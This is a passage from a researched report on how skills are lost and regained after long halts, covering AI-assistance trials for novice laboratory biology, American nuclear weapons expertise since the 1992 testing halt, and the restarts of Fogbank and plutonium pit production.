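Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use them. Montgomery cites an estimate that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties. Khan himself said that they lacked the infrastructure,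 trained workers and know-how. Libya had apparently hoped for a complete, ready-to-run package, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. He adds that such a package would have left Libya "held hostage by its supplier" for every skill it needed.

The comparison between six years and two is imperfect because the stolen design was more complicated, and Montgomery himself says that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. Pakistan might have been slow with any design. North Korea did better with help from the same network. It picked one of Khan's more advanced designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on the centrifuges.

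Montgomery says buyers like these differ in absorption capacity, meaning the money, organisation and ability to experiment that let a country adopt technology developed elsewhere. This also fits the Nth Country Experiment, since good physicists at a well-equipped laboratory could learn a great deal from published papers. Documents and machines seem to help most where people already have related skills. After a long halt, the state of the surrounding industries and universities may therefore matter as much as how complete the files are.

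### A trial of AI advice

The British laser builders whom Collins studied got stuck when they relied on written sources, and succeeded by telephoning someone who had a working laser. A large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, might take that person's place. Montgomery expects artificial intelligence to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he writes mainly about using it to detect secret programmes. The best direct test of AI advice comes from biology.

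For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

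The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, and together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show whether AI help had any effect.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. People with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task, and they succeeded about six days sooner at growing cells.

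Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit unless it was very large.

Some details suggest that the low scores reflect a lack of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that demonstration may be better than text for teaching skills such as keeping samples sterile or seeing whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow the cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. A video can pass on a skill that nobody has put into words, without the teacher being there. If that works for other skills, film of the last practitioners at work could preserve some of what their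 manuals leave out.

The AI models also got ordinary facts wrong. They often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts, found frequent bad advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The novices failed partly because the models' explicit knowledge was wrong, which better models can fix.

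### What newer models change

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, called the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice had become more accurate by 2026, and that a newer model recommended the right materials where an older one had been wrong. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so we do not know how much the better advice would help a novice in the laboratory.

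AI already helps novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models usually did better alone than when a novice used them. On a virology troubleshooting test reported by the Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. The novices did not know what to ask or which answers to believe. In the laboratory trial, according to METR, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though it is not clear that doing so would have helped.

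Models also have trouble with judgment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five agents, each met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Collins's laser builders similarly had the facts but did not know which ones mattered. The test is small, comes from a company that works in this field, and marks agents against one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a larger test of 100 routine tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra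 improved on its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short.

Linking a model to machines removes the novice. In one project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 small experiments in making proteins. The project cut the cost of a test protein to 40 percent below the previous best. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, people did only the preparation and the loading and unloading of supplies. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes a larger human role. Ginkgo's staff chose the problem and set the limits of the search, and the biggest improvement came when they upgraded two ingredients and gave GPT-5 internet access at the same time. The robots replaced hands at the bench, but the project still relied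 on people who knew how to prepare good materials and recognise a worthwhile question.

AI might also help to write the skill down while its holders are still working. In the experiment behind *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had models spell out the unspoken know-how of expert tutors, then gave the results to novice tutors who had to respond to students' mistakes. If the title's claim holds more widely, it would weaken the lesson of the weapons designer who could not get his judgment into a textbook. Tutoring is a favourable case, however, because a transcript captures most of a tutor's work. A designer deciding whether a scratched part matters leaves much less for a model to learn from.

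### One task and a working institution

Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that a novice could set up a working laboratory. They supplied the building, equipment and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and set the standard for each. An institution has to do all this itself, and it also has to decide what work is needed, notice when one person's output is spoiling another's, and replace staff who leave.

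It also has to know when it has succeeded. In the trial, assessors measured each sample against a fixed threshold. In the Nth Country Experiment, Frank and his colleagues could judge the design because they had spent years on real weapons. If a tax office wanted to take its assessments back from AI, an AI adviser might help a new official work through one return, but the officials could practise for years without improving unless someone there could tell a good assessment from a bad one. Weapons designers acquired that kind of judgment slowly. Dennis reports that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer, and that they had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

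Officials who needed a second AI system to guide every decision would depend on whoever supplied it, as Dennis describes for Libya. That might be acceptable if the second system were independent of the first and taught them enough to manage without it later. But an office that wanted the work back because it no longer trusted its AI system might have similar doubts about the second one.

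## Did American weapons skill disappear after testing stopped in 1992?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. The halt since then is the closest thing to a trial of the uninvention argument, although the country has kept both its warheads and its weapons laboratories. Three years into the halt, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the laboratories could lose knowledge even if testing was the only thing that stopped. Each year fewer designers would have seen a weapon through from the first idea to a full test. The remaining designers would still have to decide whether changes in ageing warheads mattered.

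According to veterans, staff came to trust their computer programs too much during the earlier testing halt of 1958 to 1961. When testing resumed, the laboratories could check what they had come to believe about their ageing warheads. They have had no full test to check the beliefs they have formed since 1992.

The current halt in testing has lasted 34 years. A designer who was 30 at the last test would now be 64, so most of the people who worked on full tests have probably retired or will retire soon.

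### What stopped

The government cancelled all its orders for new nuclear weapons in June 1992, according to *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002). In September, Congress added a nine-month moratorium on testing to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed under election-year pressure. The same bill paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, a state Bush thought he needed to win, according to Hugh Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist, arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there. Gusterson had begun similar fieldwork at Livermore ten years earlier.

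The laboratories had used tests to train people as well as to check weapons. Preparing one test took between six months and five years and could involve hundreds of people, from theoretical physicists to crane operators. McNamara is sure that no single person ever understood all of it. Newcomers joined one of the specialist groups and gradually took on more responsibility. Several tests were always in preparation, so they had another one to learn on. The same work also kept the stockpile young. Designers expected a newer type to replace each warhead after 15 to 20 years, and the stockpile's average age never passed 15 years. The decisions of 1992 ended both the training and the replacement of old warheads.

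In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara reports that cuts from 1993 to 1995 reduced Los Alamos from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500. Between 1993 and 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. The physicists who designed instruments for underground tests had been among the most powerful people at the laboratory, and they now had much less to do. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group in the division had lost most of its members to retirement in four years.

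### What replaced testing

The law allowed up to 15 more tests before a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, worried that these would lead to a full resumption of testing. In May 1993 she called the laboratory directors to a two-day meeting in Washington to make their case. She also invited three physicists who favoured a ban, including Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differ, but all agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director said the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests if they received the same resources as they had for testing.

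Since testing stopped, the United States has maintained its warheads through a programme called stockpile stewardship. Staff take weapons apart to look for signs of ageing, simulate explosions on computers, study the records of old tests, and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The government gave the laboratories some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world and built new research machines, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. The programme's annual budget grew from $4.5 billion at the start to over $8 billion by about 2015. Engineers now refurbish old warheads with new components to make them last longer, and every year the laboratories must certify that each type remains safe and reliable.

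Kidder had proposed a simpler arrangement, replacing ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, which is closer to what Russia went on to do. Under stewardship, each refurbishment changes the weapons a little, and the government relies on weapons scientists to judge whether the changes do harm. Kidder's approach would depend mainly on factory workers who can make the same part in the same way decades later, while stewardship depends more on designers who can tell whether a difference matters. The Americans therefore chose the method that relies more on the kind of judgment MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to fade.

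### What the designers feared

Scientists at Los Alamos told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that unless someone recorded their know-how, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons or resume producing them in 10 or 20 years. A senior designer told McNamara that his profession had never had an equivalent of the bar exam because nuclear tests had shown who was competent. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements?

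Los Alamos and Livermore began building electronic archives of drawings, memos and reports. Sandia, the laboratory that does the engineering for the other two, filmed groups of experts talking about past projects and made the recordings searchable. At Los Alamos, mid-career and senior designers set up a course called TITANS, in which new designers spent two years on classified study and then defended a thesis in front of senior ones.

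None of the laboratories committed to preserving all the old skills. Most staff were busy with the weapons they had to look after that year, and not everyone thought stewardship required every skill. Critics also saw training in those skills as a way around the test ban. In 1998 a Sandia project that managers had described as practice for their engineers ended abruptly after critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on weapons design.

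McNamara doubts that the archives could have preserved this knowledge even with full support. She spent a couple of hours watching a retired scientist write notes on data from a test in the 1980s. He explained that many things could affect the quality of the data and that someone without test experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. The people who wrote a memo while preparing a test knew what it was for, but a later reader may not know what to do with it.

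She also noticed that stewardship had often pushed aside the work of the people who worried most. Few of them believed the country could do without testing forever, and when they asked for money to preserve their skills, they were also asserting that the laboratory still needed them. Their fears could still have been justified, since the people who practise a skill are usually the first to notice it declining. But their testimony, like MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with designers who opposed a test ban, is weaker evidence because it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

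### How the skill changed

By 2006, nearly 15 years after the last test, McNamara thought the weapons programmes were "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. Los Alamos was recruiting more people than she would have expected of a laboratory that no longer designed or tested weapons. In the TITANS lectures, senior designers mixed technical lessons with stories about embarrassing failures and ideas that had unexpectedly worked. She thought these stories helped newcomers see themselves as part of the same community. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* she concludes that the institution's continuing commitment to nuclear deterrence was the main protection against lost knowledge, more important than any archive.

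Benjamin Sims, who also studied the change from inside Los Alamos, reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Some skills had been lost, along with some of the working relations between specialist groups, which he considered a kind of knowledge in themselves and called transactional knowledge. But staff who monitored ageing warheads had acquired new skills. During the Cold War, designers who expected to replace a warhead within 20 years had little reason to learn how it would behave after 40. Sims thought that weapons knowledge had changed more than it had vanished, but he still expected uninvention within a generation or two if the laboratories and plants closed.

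So far the American record supports the claim that weapons skill depends on a working community. The laboratories kept theirs after testing stopped because they had money and a related problem to work on, which counts against the idea that such a community will decline once it loses its central activity. The record doesn't test MacKenzie and Spinardi's full argument, because the laboratories stayed open and went on training successors.

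Gusterson (2005) gives a less reassuring account than McNamara. He divides the history of weapons science into charismatic, routine and virtual periods, and describes a field that matured and withered at the same time, a process he calls involution. Scientists in the virtual period have had to make sense of test data that had lain in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and convert old programs to run on very different computers.

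This work needs tacit knowledge too. When Seymour Sack, a celebrated Livermore designer, was about to retire in 2005, his colleagues called it "a blow". One designer told Gusterson that Sack had irreplaceable knowledge of the programming behind their current work, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*. The government was relying on computers to make up for the loss of testing, but some of the programs depended on Sack's knowledge.

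### How anyone would know

The most direct way to find out whether designers have kept their skill would be to have them design a weapon and test it. Without that, people tend to cite the annual assessments, in which the laboratories certify each type of warhead. These are good evidence that experts have examined the weapons carefully, but much weaker evidence of the experts' own design skill. A warhead that an earlier generation designed and tested may still work even if nobody now employed could design another.

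The assessments also come from the people whose judgment is in question. If that judgment had declined, they might not notice, as the halt of 1958 to 1961 showed. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer program was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that his judgment was good. Designers at Livermore later told him that they were confident because their experiments matched their simulations and because they agreed with one another. Agreement among experts is less reassuring when the younger ones learned from the same few teachers and use the same programs, because they have not reached their views separately.

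The laboratories' interests also make the question harder to answer. In the 1980s their leaders insisted that they could not vouch for the weapons without testing, but within a decade they were saying that they could. Gusterson was struck by how quickly Livermore built agreement among its staff around the new position. The new machines may explain some of this change, since they gave scientists new ways to study weapons. But the laboratories' funding had also come to depend on the claim that stewardship works.

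Predictions made before an experiment are a better check. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say that experiments let designers compare what their programs predict with what happens. The former director of the National Ignition Facility, for example, had predicted that by late 2012 its laser would produce more energy from fusion than it put in. According to a government report that year, its shots were releasing less energy than the simulations predicted. Livermore reached the goal in December 2022, ten years late. Its scientists had the best programs available and were still wrong about something nobody had yet done, but they could learn from repeated experiments. Laser fusion is not a warhead, however, so this is only indirect evidence about weapons skill. Evidence from the factories is more direct, such as the trouble they had making Fogbank, a classified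 warhead material, after a long gap.

One successful full test today would show that the staff could still prepare and fire a device, but it would take many more to give a new generation of designers a record like that of the old one. The laboratories could not afford to repeat tests enough times to calculate how reliable a design was. McNamara found that military planners trusted the experts because of their long record of producing devices that worked.

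### Whether testing will resume

As of early October 2026 the United States has not resumed explosive nuclear tests. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the country would return to testing on equal terms with others. He said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing and that he did not want the United States to be the only country not testing, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that a year later the US government had still not said clearly whether this meant nuclear explosions. The United States signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests but has never ratified it.

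On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the weapons complex, announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, which it said was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The explosion imitated a kind of concealed test that China has allegedly been carrying out (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The work probably gave instrument specialists useful practice, but it did not show whether anyone could still design a nuclear device.

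Full tests would give American designers new experience, but specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other states would follow and have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The government can keep designers in practice without a nuclear explosion, for example through the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which has them work on design problems.

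### Taking a weapons complex apart on purpose

Where American weapons skill declined, the decline was a side effect of other decisions. Some advocates of disarmament want governments to dismantle such skill deliberately so that they cannot easily rearm. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that disarmament should be irreversible, but few people worked out what this would require. Ritchie observes that a weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, modernising its buildings, recruiting staff and persuading politicians to support it. Drawing on research into how technologies fall out of use, he argues that a government would have to break the links between a complex's materials, skills and institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

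He uses the American complex after the Cold War to illustrate how this could begin. McNamara's fieldwork suggests why it went no further. The United States closed test facilities and lost some skills, but the laboratories survived and their staff still believed that the weapons kept the peace, so they had an institution and a reason to rebuild it when money returned.

Ritchie also notes that a country with a large civil nuclear industry or nuclear-powered submarines could rearm more easily than one without. Making disarmament as hard to reverse as possible would therefore mean restricting or even closing some of these facilities, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. He treats irreversibility as an ideal that governments can approach but not reach.

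Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects the word "irreversibility" as dishonest. He argues that a country that has built nuclear weapons from scratch once could do it again, and that it would be "vastly easier that second time" because everyone would know it was possible. He also doubts that governments should want irreversibility. After the Cold War the United States took thousands of weapons out of service but kept some in reserve, and he thinks it would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly without them. It also shrank its production plants so much that they cannot make new warheads in large numbers. He fears that this encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, since they know that rebuilding the American plants will be slow and expensive.

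In 2010 Ford had placed more weight on the difficulty of relearning. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him as saying that experts he interviewed then thought it "might scarcely be possible at all" for a workforce that had never built or tested existing American designs to rebuild them quickly and reliably. This is compatible with his 2024 position, because the experts were talking about inexperienced people rebuilding advanced warheads quickly, while in 2024 he was talking about any nuclear weapon, with no time limit. He and Ritchie agree that a determined state could probably rearm, and they disagree more about whether making rearmament harder would make the world safer.

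South Africa has come closest to closing a nuclear weapons programme completely, though its civil nuclear industry survived. Ritchie cites a study by Steven Flank that traced how the people and organisations behind the programme came together and later dispersed. Ford attributes the decision to disarm mainly to politics, as the white minority government was giving way to majority rule and the communist threat that had preoccupied it had disappeared. No later South African government has tried to build the weapons again, so how much of the skill remains has not been tested.

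## What happened when closed weapons production lines were restarted?

The laboratories that design American warheads stayed open after 1992, but some of the factory lines that supplied them closed. Stockpile stewardship later required materials that nobody had made for years. Restarting a line directly tests whether skill has been lost, because a batch either meets its specification or fails.

### Making Fogbank a second time

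The best-documented restart is that of Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989 and shut the line down in the early 1990s. In 2000 NNSA, the agency in charge of the weapons complex, began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required new Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the programme. According to its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA knew from the start that making Fogbank was one of its highest risks. The factory had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the production line, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

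NNSA's managers made a sensible plan to open a new plant in March 2005, which they thought would leave enough time to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

They dropped the substitute almost at once, partly because they were confident that Y-12 could make Fogbank again, having made it before. The computer models of the time could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy strongly preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. That project had run about two years late and cost over $300 million more than planned, partly because the factories were out of practice.

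The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It restarted in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality, but they did less of this work than planned.

The new plant opened about a year late. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA imposed stricter ones. The W76 programme manager could not settle the dispute because a different office oversaw the plant's construction.

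In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories, and started work on a substitute after all. Even so, the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| New plant opens | March 2005 | About a year later |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
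| Navy begins replacing its old W76s | April 2008 | After May 2009 |

Accounts differ on when the Navy received the first refurbished warhead. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted it into the stockpile, but in late May the Los Angeles Times reported that NNSA had not yet delivered one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) pointed out the contradiction. That August, in answers that the Center reproduced, NNSA said it had resolved all the problems with Fogbank. NNSA finished refurbishing the W76s in December 2018.

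### What the delay cost

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing Fogbank production took $22 million and developing the substitute took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby for a year. Some of that money went to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble, so the loss of skill in Fogbank production had also put skills at Pantex at risk.

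Other accounts report the costs differently. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* describes the $69 million as money spent after the Code Blue to rediscover a working process, though less than a third of it went on fixing production. Another reported total, $92 million, counts the substitute twice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that the Washington Post put the price of the new plant at $23 million, which is GAO's figure for the substitute. GAO's figures are the most reliable because GAO had access to the programme's plans and budgets and broke the total down. They exclude the cost of building the plant, so the $69 million covers the delay and its remedies but not the full cost of getting Fogbank back.

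### An impurity that nobody knew mattered

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained what had gone wrong. The new team ran into failures like those the original makers had noted decades earlier. Investigators traced the trouble to an impurity. The original purification step had left some of it behind, which slightly changed the material's structure in a way that a later step depended on. The new plant's better purification step removed more of the impurity and made the product worse.

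The original makers had never documented the impurity's role, tested for it or controlled it. Nobody at Y-12 had ever known that the process depended on the impurity, so this knowledge had been neither explicit nor tacit, and Y-12 had not forgotten it. Even if all the original makers had come out of retirement, they could not have told the new team what was missing.

Better records might still have helped. If the original staff had described their purification method completely, and the new team had copied it exactly, the impurity would have been there even if nobody understood why. Cleaner ingredients must have looked like a harmless improvement. Collins's laser builders could visit a laboratory with a working laser, but the new team at Y-12 had no working production line to visit.

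Once the investigators understood the impurity, they worked out how much of it the material needed. Staff now add that amount in a separate step and check it. NNSA said the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The agency was defending itself when it said this, but the new process is certainly better understood than the old one, which had depended on the impurity by accident.

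This was reinvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, but it suggests that what people rebuild after a loss isn't necessarily inferior. Because they had to start again, the people restarting production investigated something the original staff had no reason to question while it was going well.

The Fogbank team also had advantages that a country rearming after two generations might lack. The pilot plant had survived, many old W76s still contained the original material, and people at the weapons laboratories could judge whether a new batch was good enough. Without those people, the factory might not have known that its first batches were bad. A tax office taking its assessments back from AI would also need people who could judge whether an assessment was good enough.

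### Lost skill or poor management?

Some observers blame the delay mainly on management. GAO concluded that NNSA might have avoided or reduced the delays and extra cost by carrying out its own plan. The Arms Control Association described the W76 refurbishment as "fraught with program mismanagement". In its reply to GAO, NNSA accepted that its funding choices had kept it from completing the risk plan for one of the weapons.

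The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the old warheads could not be maintained indefinitely and that the country should design new ones. The group thinks the Los Alamos article shows that the government only had to give the work some emphasis. NNSA said in August 2009 that any new production line for a complex material has this sort of trouble, and that retirements had made it worse.

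All of these accounts suit the people who gave them. Supporters of new warheads had a stronger case if old skills were disappearing for good, while a group that wants disarmament benefited from the idea that existing programmes were enough. GAO found faults in management, and its job is to look for them.

NNSA had allowed two and a half years between opening the new plant and finishing the first warhead. The plant opened a year late and the warhead was finished a year late, so the interval was about as long as planned. Poor management therefore explains most of the missed deadline. Lost skill helps to explain why NNSA needed to allow so much time in the first place.

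The estimate may have come out right only because of the Code Blue. Without help from across the weapons complex, the investigators might have taken much longer to find the impurity. More work in the pilot plant might have revealed the problem earlier, depending on whether staff there used the new purification step.

The two explanations overlap. GAO thought the contractor's lack of recent experience in building such plants and applying the safety rules had made problems more likely. Y-12 had gone 30 years without a new manufacturing facility and was out of practice at building one as well as at making Fogbank, so some of what GAO classed as poor management was organisational forgetting.

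Fogbank was only one material, yet its recovery had to compete with other refurbishments for money, and NNSA moved funds away from the pilot plant. A government rebuilding a whole weapons complex would have to relearn many such processes at once, with the same few specialists needed for all of them. The time it took to recover Fogbank is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole job would take.

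### Ways around a restart

NNSA sometimes managed without remaking a lost material. When it refurbished the B61 bomb, it planned to reuse a plastic part from the old weapons, but tests showed that the plastic, which NNSA no longer made, did not work properly under certain conditions. Staff spent $11 million trying to develop something better and failed.

They got out of this difficulty mostly by luck. The plastic had failed to meet a requirement from the 1960s, which the military decided it no longer needed. The government was also dismantling other B61s, which contained the same plastic, and it cut the number to be refurbished by about two-thirds. Reusing old parts can postpone the need for a skill until the parts run out.

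NNSA has since regained the ability to make at least one more material. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced on 5 November that the country could again produce a specialised material for its warheads after a gap of 20 years. For Fogbank, about 19 years passed between the end of the old production and the first warhead with the new material. Both gaps were short enough that people who had worked on the original lines were still alive, whether or not anyone consulted them.

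### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

The United States has had much more trouble restarting production of plutonium pits, the cores of its nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made most of them. It stopped production in 1989, after federal agents investigating environmental crimes raided it, and contractors later demolished it.

The plant closed and its workers dispersed, but the country kept the records. Jason Kritter, who runs the division that looks after weapons data at Los Alamos, writes in the laboratory's own magazine that Rocky Flats staff built thousands of pits and "documented every process in detail" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory has reason to present its archives favourably. It has also built a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million weapons documents and answers questions with passages from them. Terrier's manager calculated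 that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the collection without such software.

Pit production had better records than Fogbank but took longer to restart, which suggests that good records were not enough. Los Alamos delivered its first new pit for the stockpile in 2007, made about 30 over the next few years and then stopped. In 2013 the lab's director paused work in the plutonium building because of safety problems. In October 2024 NNSA certified the first pit for a new version of the W87, 35 years after Rocky Flats closed its line.

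The pits made after 2007 suggest that a lack of skill was not the main obstacle. Los Alamos had long worked with plutonium on a small scale, and its staff could make a pit that the laboratories would accept, but they did not have a factory. Plutonium is toxic, radioactive and dangerous to store in quantity, so a factory needs special buildings and strict safety rules, which are slow and expensive to put in place. Demand was also low for years because the government was shrinking the stockpile and refurbishing existing warheads.

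Demand for pits is no longer low. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the law requires NNSA to become able to make 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible". A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the goal to at least 180 a year by 2050. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), the head of NNSA told a House subcommittee in April that Los Alamos would make at least 100 pits by the end of 2028, then reach a rate of 30 a year and eventually more than 60. He asked for $4.9 billion for pit production in the coming financial year, about 70 times the extra cost of the Fogbank delay.

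A second plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is still years from producing pits. NNSA approved full construction of the plant's main building only in October 2026, as Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reports.

Williams blamed decades of underinvestment for the loss of "critical capabilities", though he also acknowledged "embarrassing schedule delays and cost overruns" on NNSA's large projects. He had reason to stress underinvestment because he was asking for a larger budget. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object that NNSA is cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight. They also say that leading scientists doubt that the problem the new pits are meant to solve is real. How long the restart takes will therefore depend partly on how much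 risk and expense the government will accept, a factor largely separate from how much people remember of Rocky Flats.

Skill may matter more as production grows. A few specialists can make a handful of pits by giving each one their full attention, but a factory making 80 a year needs several shifts of workers, inspectors and maintenance staff who can rely on one another. Much of what they need to know will be collective tacit knowledge that no current team has. NNSA is therefore building a training centre at Savannah River where workers can practise without plutonium. Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* reports that the first equipment arrived in September.

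Restarting production of tritium, a gas that decays and has to be replaced regularly in warheads, has gone better. The United States stopped making it in 1988, when its last military production reactor shut down, and resumed in 2003 in a power reactor in Tennessee. Williams said that annual output rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025, and credited a workforce whose production had continued "uninterrupted". That fits the years since the restart but not the 15 before it. NNSA could use a power reactor that was already running, so the success is weak evidence about how well the old skill had survived.

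Lithium shows the difference between keeping skills and keeping buildings more clearly. Y-12 stopped enriching lithium in the 1960s and has since worked from existing and recycled material. According to Williams, the plant still delivers lithium products every year from buildings that date from the Second World War. Its staff still know how to make those products, but the buildings are now dangerous to work in, and NNSA has sent the replacement's design back to be redone because it had become too expensive and too slow.

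## How fast do skills fade, and when is the loss permanent?

The United States went more than 15 years without making Fogbank or plutonium pits for its stockpile, and nobody measured how quickly the skill declined. Economists have tried to measure such declines in ordinary manufacturing, where a factory's costs roughly indicate its skill. Psychologists have tested people after weeks or months without practice. These studies show how a loss begins, but none covers a period close to two generations. To know when a loss becomes permanent, we also have to count the people who could still teach.

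### A formula for forgetting

A factory that makes the same thing repeatedly usually gets better at it. Each time it doubles the total number it has ever made, the cost of one more unit falls by roughly the same percentage, a relationship known as the learning curve. In the simplest version, a unit made ten years ago counts as much as one made last week. To allow for organisational forgetting, economists replace the running total with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

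E(t) = r × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the stock in month t, r is the share of the stock the factory retains from one month to the next, and q(t−1) is the number of units it made in the previous month. Unit cost is proportional to E to the power of −b, so a larger b means faster learning.

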